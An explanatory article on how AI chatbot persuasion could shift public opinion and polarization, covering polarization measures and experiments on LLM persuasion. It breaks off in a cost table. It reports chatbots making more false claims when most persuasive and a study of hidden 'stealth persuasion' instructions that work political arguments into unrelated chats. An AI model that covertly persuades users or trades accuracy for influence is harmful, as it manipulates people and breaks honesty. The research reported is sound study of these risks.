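# How AI persuasion could change the long-run distribution of public opinion and polarization

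## What the distribution of opinion is, and how polarization is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people think. It mostly involves large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can argue a case in ordinary language, answer objections and fit each message to its reader. One model can hold millions of conversations at once. Most experiments measure the effect of a single conversation on one person's view. It is harder to tell whether years of such conversations with a large part of the public would leave people's opinions closer together, further apart or clustered in opposing camps.

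The distribution of opinion on an issue is how many people hold each position. Very different distributions can have the same average. For example, three towns of 110 people each could rate a policy from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favor) and all average 5. In the united town, everyone answers 5. In the scattered town, ten people choose each whole number from 0 to 10. In the split town, 55 people answer 2 and 55 answer 8. A persuader could turn the united town into the split town by moving half its people down three points and the other half up three points, and a poll that tracked only the average would show no change.

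Real countries are much like the towns. In *What Societies Are Polarized About*, Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026) placed 2.13 million survey respondents from 155 countries on five scales, including social liberalism and economic left-right. On every scale, a country's average was only weakly related to how widely its citizens disagreed. The correlations between average and spread ranged from -0.23 to +0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 or -1 means a perfect one.

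### The main measures and what they miss

Polarization is how divided a population is, and the usual measure is spread. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation (SD) is its square root, which is in the same units as the scale. By this measure the scattered town (SD 3.16) is slightly more polarized than the split town (SD 3.00), though most people would say the opposite. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) explains that variance falls when people cluster around the average of their own group. A society can therefore form camps while its variance goes down.

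The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed an index in 1994 that rewards tight and distant groups. In a common form it reads

P = Σᵢ Σⱼ nᵢ^(1+α) nⱼ dᵢⱼ

where nᵢ is the share of people at position i and dᵢⱼ is the distance between positions i and j. With α at 0 the formula gives the expected distance between two people picked at random, as the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) explains. With α above 0, large groups of like-minded people count for more than their numbers alone would give them. Setting α to 1 reverses the order of the two divided towns:

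| Town | Average | SD | Expected distance between two random people | Esteban-Ray index (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scattered | 5 | 3.16 | 3.64 | 0.33 |
| Split | 5 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.50 |

The drawback of this measure is that researchers have to choose α and decide whether a person at 7.9 and a person at 8 belong to the same group.

Many political decisions are between two policies, so the distribution of opinion reduces to one number, the share p who support one of them. The variance of opinion is then p(1-p), which is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.09 when 90% are on one side, and 0.25, its maximum, at an even split. Doubling it gives the chance that two people picked at random disagree. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) uses this variance to measure polarization in a formal model of what powerful persuaders would choose to do with public opinion.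 Kunievsky describes the measure as convenient for a two-policy setting, without claiming that it captures everything people mean by polarization. It ignores how far apart people's views are, so a public split evenly over a small change in parking fees scores the same as one split evenly over secession. It also counts any shrinking of a large majority as polarization. If support for a policy drops from 90% to 60%, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.24, even if everyone who switched went from mildly supporting the policy to mildly opposing it.

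Researchers who study the United States often measure the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican instead. This gap can grow even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose people in the scattered town at first join two parties at random, so both parties average about 5. Later everyone below 5 moves to one party, everyone above 5 moves to the other, and the people at 5 leave both. The parties now average 2 and 8. The gap has grown from about 0 to 6, which is what the split town would have if each camp had its own party, but the SD has stayed at 3.16. Political scientists call this sorting. A chatbot would produce it just by telling people which party already matched their views.

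*A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026) avoids the effect of sorting by ignoring party labels. It uses an algorithm to divide survey respondents into two groups, placing people with similar answers to 14 political questions together. It then measures how far apart the groups are, how similar the views within each group are, and how equal the groups are in size. In the United States, the distance between the groups' average positions, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024, while the other two measures hardly changed. Average opinion moved left over the same years because the left-leaning group moved left and the right-leaning group barely moved. The distance was roughly flat until 2008, grew until 2020 and then fell slightly, so the rise came before chatbots had a mass audience. Attributing a later increase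 to AI would require showing that the increase exceeds what the older causes would have produced.

These measures all concern views on policy. Affective polarization is dislike of people on the other political side, and it can grow while policy views stay the same. The standard measure is the feeling thermometer, on which survey respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In live interviews, Americans' average rating of the opposite party fell from 48 in 1978 to 26 in 2024, according to Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025). Ratings of people's own party hardly changed over that period, moving from 70.7 to 70.1 according to the University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes* page. That page shows the opposite party's rating falling further, to 20.6. The difference probably comes from the mix of survey methods, since people who fill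 in the questionnaire alone give ratings some 6 to 8 points colder than people who talk to an interviewer. A low rating does not necessarily mean hatred, and respondents may be thinking of party leaders more than of their neighbors.

Dislike and disagreement also vary separately across countries. In *Towards global equity in political polarization research*, Falkenberg, Cinelli and colleagues (2025) point to the Netherlands, which has substantial ideological division without much hostility between parties, and to Montenegro and Serbia, where hostility is severe although the main parties are largely moderate. They also cite survey evidence from 53 countries in which high affective polarization was associated with democratic backsliding, but high ideological polarization was not. This is only a correlation, and backsliding may well cause hostility as much as hostility causes backsliding. Still,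 a study of AI persuasion that tracks only policy views could miss the kind of division that should most concern people worried about democracy.

*SimPol* (2026), a simulation study of European opinion, lists nine ways to measure polarization on a single scale. Results can depend on the questionnaire as well as the formula. Ibrahim and colleagues compared how much each issue divided people in two survey programs that had covered the same country. The two programs' results correlated at only 0.17 on average, compared with 0.49 for two rounds of the same program. To support a claim that AI has polarized a country, researchers therefore need to use the same measure and the same questions before and after.

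### Why one effect can narrow or widen opinion

The split town has camps at 2 and 8. If a chatbot moves each listener there by exactly one point, the effect on the town's distribution of opinion depends on who hears which argument.

If the chatbot argues against whatever each person believes, the camps move from 2 and 8 to 3 and 7, and the SD falls from 3 to 2. If it argues for what each person already believes, the camps move to 1 and 9, and the SD rises to 4. In both cases, each person moves one point and the average stays at 5. If the chatbot argues for the policy to everyone, the camps move to 3 and 9, which raises the average to 6 and leaves the SD at 3. If only the people who already support the policy hear that message, the camps end at 2 and 9, with an average of 5.5 and an SD of 3.5.

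In all four cases, half the town scores below 5 and half above. If people vote for the policy whenever they score above 5, the share in favor, p, stays at one half and p(1-p) stays at 0.25. The two-policy measure changes only when someone crosses 5, so the town can move a long way toward agreement or open conflict without changing the votes.

In simulations, the distribution of opinion also depends on who talks to whom. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), populations of AI agents debated a philosophical puzzle in pairs. Networks with plenty of contact between the two sides helped the agents converge, while networks that mostly linked agents on the same side could preserve the division. The outcome also varied with the language model behind the agents, which is a reason to be careful about applying the result to people.

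### From one conversation to a whole population

In *Information, Values, and Opinion* (1991), the political scientist John Zaller treated opinion change as two steps, receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it. An argument therefore has no effect on someone who never encounters it. Zaller extended the idea to citizens who face two opposing streams of messages, and in his 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, he made the steps part of a general model.

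According to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a Masaryk University teaching sheet, people who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to come across messages about it and understand them. People resist arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. So engagement makes people more likely to receive a message but also better able to resist it. As an invented example, suppose highly engaged opponents of a policy receive 90% of the messages in its favor and accept 10% of those, moderately engaged opponents receive 50% and accept 40%, and inattentive opponents receive 10% and would accept 70%. Then 9% of the messages succeed with the highly engaged, 20% with the moderately engaged and 7% with the inattentive. The people who are easiest to persuade in a laboratory may therefore be hard to persuade in practice, because few messages reach them.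 If they began to encounter political arguments in a chatbot they already used for other things, more messages could reach and persuade them.

Two decades later, Zaller (2012) argued in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that the core of the model was sound but that his book had overstated how far elites can shape opinion. He was troubled by evidence that voters adopt their party leaders' positions in surveys but then give those positions little weight when they vote. Nearly all experiments on AI persuasion measure survey answers, so the opinion changes they find may also have little effect on how people vote.

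Researchers report the results of those experiments in two main units. A percentage point is one person in a hundred changing sides, so a rise in support from 40% to 45% is five percentage points. When the outcome is a position on a scale, researchers often divide the shift by the SD, which lets them compare a study that uses a 5-point scale with one that uses a 100-point scale. In the split town, where the SD is 3, a shift of 0.3 points is 0.1 SD. For comparison, people over 65 are 0.25 SD more socially conservative than people under 30 in the typical country that Ibrahim and colleagues measured.

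A shift measured in standard deviations (SD) doesn't convert to percentage points of support at a fixed rate, because the change in support depends on how many people are near the dividing line. If opinion follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 SD toward a policy raises support by about four percentage points when half the public already supports it, but by about two when only a tenth does. In the split town, the same shift doesn't change support at all, because no one is close enough to the line to cross it.

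Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, applied Zaller's two steps to AI and argued that most earlier work had measured only acceptance, since participants in an experiment have to read the message. Putting reception back in, and adding time, gives a simple piece of accounting:

shift in the population = reach × effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts

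Reach is the share of the population that receives the message. In one experiment, a chatbot arguing for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition raised support for that policy by about 13 percentage points. On an index of three related questions, the effect was 0.363 points on a five-point scale immediately afterwards and 0.206 points five weeks later, so about 57% of it remained. If a tenth of a country had such a conversation, and the increase in support for the policy faded at the same rate as the effect on the index, national support five weeks later would be up by 0.10 × 13 × 0.57, or roughly 0.7 percentage points. This estimate assumes that people reached by a real campaign would respond like paid survey participants, and it leaves out anything they might pass on to friends.

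The formula gives the change in the average. To find the change in the distribution, we have to apply it separately to each part of the public. Suppose chatbots in the split town give each camp arguments for its own side, with an effect of one point, half of which lasts. If they reach 40% of the supporters but only 10% of the opponents, the supporters' average goes from 8 to 8.2 and the opponents' from 2 to 1.95. The town's average rises by less than a tenth of a point, but the distance between the camps grows by a quarter of a point.

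## What makes a persuasive AI conversation work

Researchers know more about the effect on the people a message reaches than about the other two terms in that formula. Nearly all their evidence comes from overt persuasion, in which a language model openly argues one side of an issue. People who expect AI to be a new kind of persuader usually point to its ability to personalize arguments, adapt to each reply and work at great scale, and to the ever larger models that developers are building.

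In experiments, back-and-forth conversation makes AI a good deal more persuasive, while personalization adds little. Larger models persuade somewhat better, but training and instructions matter more than size. Much of the effect seems to depend on how many factual claims a model can fit into a conversation.

### Conversation, size, training and instructions

The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. It reports three experiments in Britain with a total of 76,977 participants, recruited through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then chatted for two to ten turns with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707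 issues. Afterwards they rated their agreement again. The average condition had an effect of 9.4 points, measured as the difference between participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

To measure what conversation adds, the researchers gave some participants a 200-word message to read instead. Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) further than its written messages did. With the larger GPT-4.5, the gain was 3.6 points (52%). Adaptation may not explain all of this gain, because a nine-minute conversation also has room for many more facts than a 200-word message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in two smaller American studies.

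Model size increased persuasion less than many people had feared. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. There was no reliable link between computation and persuasion among commercial models, which each company fine-tunes differently. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. That is more than the 3.2 points the overall trend predicts from using a hundred times more computation than the largest models of the time.

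The two versions differed in their post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a text-predicting model behaves. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two kinds of post-training for persuasion. Training models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations made no significant difference. Reward modeling worked better. The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This increased the open-source models' persuasive effect by 2.3 points. It raised one small model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The largest gain from post-training was 51%, although commercial models improved by only about 0.6 points on average. A campaign with little money could therefore build a strong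 persuader without access to the biggest models.

Persuasiveness also depended on the prompt, the written instructions that tell a model how to behave. The researchers assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. A prompt to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques well regarded by campaigners did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views. Another prompt described all the strategies and let the model switch between them, but it also worked less well than the prompt to use facts.

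### More facts, and more false ones

To find out why that instruction worked, Hackenburg and colleagues counted every fact-checkable claim, 466,769 in total. Prompts that produced more claims also moved people further, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The correlation across prompts was 0.76, but the plausible range ran from 0.05 to 0.99. Across all experimental conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion, and 75% among commercial models.

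A language model with web search then rated the accuracy of each claim, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of model, training, prompt and personalization. Those conversations moved people 15.9 points, and 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

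The evidence suggests that the falsehoods did not cause the persuasion. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, although this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Inaccurate claims also had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, and training by imitation made models more accurate without making them less persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly. If so, a rule requiring persuasive chatbots to be accurate would improve what people learn from them but leave much of their persuasive power intact.

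Facts were also important in election experiments that Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans chatted with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The conversations raised support for the AI's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). This effect is larger than political advertising usually has, but much smaller than the effects on policy views in the *Levers* study.

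According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), AI conversations moved Trump supporters almost four points toward Harris, and shifts among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland reached ten points. The effect was also in double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had probably heard far more about Trump than about psychedelics policy, so a new fact could make less difference to their view of him.

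Lin's team looked for 27 strategies in the conversations and found that supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of successful persuasion. In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning candidates, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in the models' knowledge.

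### Why personalization adds so little

Long before chatbots, political campaigns used microtargeting, tailoring messages to individuals or small groups. It was expensive because someone had to profile people and write many versions of each message, but language models removed most of the cost of writing. Microtargeting also assumes that different people respond differently to the same message, which some researchers dispute, as Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explain in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025).

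Early results suggested that tailoring messages to their recipients would make AI more persuasive. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes how Matz and colleagues used language models in 2024 to match messages to people's psychological profiles in marketing, politics and health. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that such messages were significantly more persuasive than untailored AI appeals. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent.

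Larger and later experiments have found much smaller effects from personalization. The *Levers* study tested three methods. One added each participant's initial rating and written explanation to the model's instructions. The other two used this information in post-training, along with nine further details such as age, ideology and party. On average, personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 points, and no method increased it by more than one point.

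The election experiments show how easily researchers can overestimate the effect of personalization. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that Lin and colleagues tailored the chatbot's answers to each participant's political preferences in three experiments. A later analysis of the conversations identified personalization as the most effective strategy. Lin and colleagues then ran a fourth experiment in which some participants got untailored answers, and found no significant difference.

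Tailoring can even make an assistant less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people to decide on the budget for an invented flood-barrier project. Participants read an expert recommendation, then talked to an assistant that argued against it. The assistant was most persuasive when it was plain and neutral. It was less persuasive when it explained its arguments through the participant's job or hobbies, or when it used a warm tone with praise and emojis, but doing both worked about as well as doing neither. The tailored assistant announced that it was drawing on the person's background, so a subtler version might have done better.

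Supporters of tailoring can reply that most experiments use the wrong information. Teeny and Matz, cited by Yazan and colleagues, argue that people respond to tailoring only on traits that matter to them, such as personality or moral values, and that age or party may not qualify. The *Levers* experiments used people's own explanations of their views, which should have helped. But these experiments compare a model given information about the listener in advance with one that can get it only from the conversation. People say what worries them as they talk, so even the untailored model soon has information it can use.

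A persuader could still use personal data to choose whom to approach. As in the split town, that choice may affect the distribution of opinion more than the wording does.

### Campaign ads and expert persuaders

Until 2025 the evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a negligible average difference of 0.02 SD between AI and human persuasiveness. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Seven of the 12 comparisons used single messages instead of conversations. Results also varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to how persuasive a newer model can be in a long conversation.

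Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in the United States. In their first experiment, chatbots raised support for in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An overlapping team had earlier tested an older model and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chatbots arguing against a higher minimum wage shifted opinion by 13.6 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for an ad, although the researchers had to estimate the ad's effect from the earlier experiment. Both comparisons were between a conversation of several minutes and a video of at most one minute.

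Their second experiment, in November 2025, compared four models, each arguing against the participant's existing view. The table shows how many percentage points support moved toward the chatbot's position.

| Model | Developer | All conversations | Plain prompt | Prompt to use facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
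| Gemini 3 | Google | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The margins of error on these combined figures are wide, but the ranking was the same on both issues. The prompt that had worked best in the *Levers* study nearly halved GPT-5's effect. Chen and colleagues used another AI model to rate the strategies in each conversation. Citing sources and numbers had no detectable association with how far people moved, but suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, was strongly associated with it. GPT-5 made many such suggestions with the plain prompt. The causation may run the other way, since a model may be more likely to propose action to someone who already sounds convinced. Still, telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive.

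The hardest test of AI against human persuaders comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, and the University of Oxford. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy positions by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The AI systems included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, all prompted to use facts.

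The researchers tried hard to find people who could persuade better than the AI. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept the best. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The debaters voted on which positions to argue and did about eight hours of paid research. The most persuasive people in each group won prizes of up to £1,000.

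| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive than every human group, and in the first two experiments, none of the 275 individual humans had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average of 13.9 points. A campaign that relies on people has to search for talent and still ends up with a few good persuaders and many average ones. With AI, it could give every voter a persuader better than the champions, which may be the most important way AI persuasion scales.

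For the coaching experiment, 43 debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practice against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. The gap between them and the AI, measured within each experiment, shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

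The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write about 54 words per message, while the unrestricted AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. The restricted AI could still adapt to every reply, and its conversations had as many turns as before, but it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how well the AI had understood them.

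Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. This supports the idea that AI is more persuasive because it makes more claims, but it does not resolve the conflict with Chen and colleagues, because every AI in these comparisons was prompted to use facts. Shorter messages also leave less room for everything else, including examples and reassurance. The human persuaders also could not paste in prepared answers, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out text written by AI.

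### Changing minds and prompting action

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence. The canvassers worked by text, and may do better or worse in person.

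How much an AI conversation changes people's opinions may be a poor guide to how much it changes their actions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI made British participants 13 to 20 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The AI models and prompts that changed opinions the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight in the other. With so few conditions, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation.

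Adapting strategy during a conversation may help more with actions than with opinions. Prompting the model to concentrate on facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight prompts for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 percentage points. The most effective prompt for signatures, which let the model combine all the strategies and choose between them as it went, raised signing by 24 points.

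The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A campaign of such conversations could bring people's views closer together while making one side more active. A survey of policy views would detect only the first change.

### Who moves, and what that does to the distribution

People who disagreed with the chatbot at the start also moved furthest in the studies that measured only opinion. In the *Levers* study, they moved 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. People who already agree have less room to move up the scale, which probably explains part of the difference.

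If a chatbot with these effects argued for the policy to everyone in the split town, opponents would move from 2 to about 3.5. Supporters would have to move from 8 to about 8.4 for the town's average shift to be 0.94 points. The SD would fall from 3 to 2.4. A one-sided campaign that reached everyone would therefore narrow the spread of opinion while moving the average toward its own position, though in this town it would not change any votes.

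Some real opponents are closer to switching sides. In the study of expert persuaders, 48% of people who initially opposed the position supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. If every opponent in an evenly divided public talked to a chatbot and 48% switched, support would rise from 50% to 74% and the variance p(1-p) would fall from 0.25 to 0.19. If only 10% supported the policy at first, support would rise to 53% and the variance would rise from 0.09 to 0.25. These figures are upper limits, since some people would have changed their answers anyway and large majorities may hold firmer views. But the same persuasive power can reduce or increase this measure of polarization, depending on where public opinion starts.

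Rival campaigns with equally good models might not cancel each other out. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opponents of two liberal policies 26 percentage points toward support, but moved supporters only 12 points toward opposition. The other models showed the same imbalance. It may come from the models, the people who join Prolific or the choice of issues, and the experiment cannot show which.

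### The effect on people willing to talk

All these experiments skip the hardest part of a real campaign, which is getting someone to talk. The researchers paid participants, about £12 an hour in the study of expert persuaders, where a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. In the *Levers* study, people could stop after two turns and keep their fee, but they averaged seven, so they seem to have found the conversations interesting. They had already signed up for a study and set aside the time, though. Outside experiments, few people have long political conversations with a chatbot that is trying to persuade them.

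The participants also didn't hear from the other side. A voter in a real campaign may see an opposing ad an hour later or talk the issue over with a friend. Most experimenters measured opinions within minutes of the conversation, and much of the change fades over the following months.

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence of how far a conversation moves people who agree to have one, but not of how it would affect people who would close the window at the first message. Those people may hold stronger views than the participants, or they may be like the inattentive citizens in Zaller's model, who are hard to reach but easy to persuade.

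## How often persuasion reaches people outside experiments

Even a very persuasive chatbot can barely change national opinion if few people talk to it. Raising support for a policy by 20 percentage points among 1% of the public adds only 0.2 points nationally. A message that raised support by just half a point would add slightly more, 0.25 points, if it reached half the public.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

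Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a company could shift its users' opinions by quietly changing a chatbot's instructions. Something similar had happened in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were so out of place that they made the news. The researchers studied a subtler approach they called stealth persuasion, in which the chatbot works arguments into conversations about other topics without announcing them.

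The researchers built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice and image generation, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 3,160 took part. For the first four weeks everyone used an ordinary version, and people could bring over their preferences from the chatbot they already used. Their trust in the new chatbot rose slightly during this time. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three groups for eight weeks. One group of 1,422 used a version with a hidden persuasive instruction. A control group of 1,106 kept the ordinary version. The remaining 632 also kept the ordinary version but had one overtly persuasive conversation at the end. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

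The topic was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money or automation. The hidden instruction required the model to argue against the participant's existing position on UBI. The model had to wait for a natural opening, add only a sentence or two, and raise the subject at most once per conversation.

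Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then put an economics story in every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had had at least one conversation that mentioned UBI. Reaching that many people without those changes would have taken about 11 more weeks. The chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

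The table compares each treatment with people who had not received it.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question UBI index | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Same shift in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a UBI of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Rise in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

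The stealth effect on the index is hard to distinguish from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly 0 to 0.069 SD. The interval for the effect on support for $1,500 a month runs from -1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks found no detectable effect at any point and no sign of one building up.

Because the chatbot argued against each person's view, both treatments brought supporters and opponents closer together. Stealth persuasion moved opponents 0.057 SD toward UBI and supporters 0.022 SD away from it, so the gap between the two groups' averages shrank by about 0.08 SD. The overt conversation moved opponents 0.22 SD and supporters 0.42 SD, shrinking the gap by 0.64 SD. A company that wanted UBI would instead push everyone toward it, and the gap might hardly change. Supporters of UBI moved further than opponents in the overt conversations, but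 in the benchmark by Chen, Kalla and Le, opponents of two liberal policies were easier to move than supporters. Which side is easier to move therefore probably depends on the issue.

### Where the effect went

Low reach explains only part of the tenfold difference. Assignment to the stealth group made people 51 percentage points more likely to hear the chatbot argue its assigned side. Dividing the overall effect by that increase gives an estimated effect of 0.068 SD on people who heard the argument because of the experiment, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation.

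Time may explain some of the rest. Participants could have heard about UBI at any point in the eight weeks, while the researchers measured the overt effect straight after the conversation. About a quarter of participants had a natural opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey. Among them, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14 SD. When Velez and colleagues widened the window to a week, the estimate fell to 0.087 SD. On these figures, incomplete reach roughly halved the effect, the passage of time roughly halved it again, and the weaker message cut what was left by a factor of about 2.6. This breakdown is rough, since people who happened to discuss money the day before a survey may differ from everyone else.

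In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named UBI contained only 54 words in total, compared with 212 in the overt chat. If AI persuades mainly by fitting many claims into a long exchange, a passing remark loses most of that advantage.

To test whether more persuasive conversations had a larger effect, the researchers reran each participant's earlier conversations with the persuasive instruction and predicted how many openings for persuasion that person would offer. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Both averages are small, so this does not rule out an effect from dozens of such conversations.

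The models could persuade people in other settings. A similar hidden instruction worked better in a side test where the researchers paid people to discuss the relevant topic. In an earlier test on Prolific, one overt conversation about UBI moved participants by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, the optional one. Both effects are well above the 0.36 SD from the overt conversation among registered voters. Regular survey-takers may be easier to persuade, in which case laboratory results overstate even the effect of a full conversation on the wider public.

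Subtle persuasion also made the chatbot a less appealing product. People in the stealth group were slightly more likely to find it biased, and 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They sent about as many messages as the control group, but they were paid to use the chatbot, and customers elsewhere could switch to a competitor. A company could get a larger effect by raising politics more often or arguing harder, but users would notice sooner. Outsiders could also notice by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers had become more political.

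Velez and colleagues say their result could be too high because they chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, paid people to chat, and added features that created openings for persuasion. They would expect an even smaller effect on a more polarized issue or in a prominent election. They also give reasons the result could be too low. They kept the instruction mild and did not train the models to persuade. Users had only four weeks to get to know the chatbot, and they knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have put them on guard. The chatbot added opinions to its replies but did not draw on slanted sources, which might have worked better. A company could also try to push users left or right on many issues at once, although that would give auditors more chances to catch it.

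### What it costs to persuade a voter

A campaign cannot rewrite a popular chatbot's instructions, so it has to get voters to talk to a chatbot of its own. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of this in a 2026 study in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. They started from their finding that a chatbot and a video each left support for in-state tuition about five percentage points higher after a month.

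For ordinary campaigning, the researchers used an unskippable YouTube ad, which campaign practitioners said had recently cost about $50 per 1,000 views. People pay less attention to an ad at home than in an experiment, so the researchers asked 12 academics and practitioners how much of the experimental effect would remain. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, which reduced the five-point effect to 0.05 points, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 views, at a cost of $100.

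Researchers tried three ways of finding people to talk to an AI chatbot. Each conversation cost about five cents in computing, and nearly all the money went on getting people to start one.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
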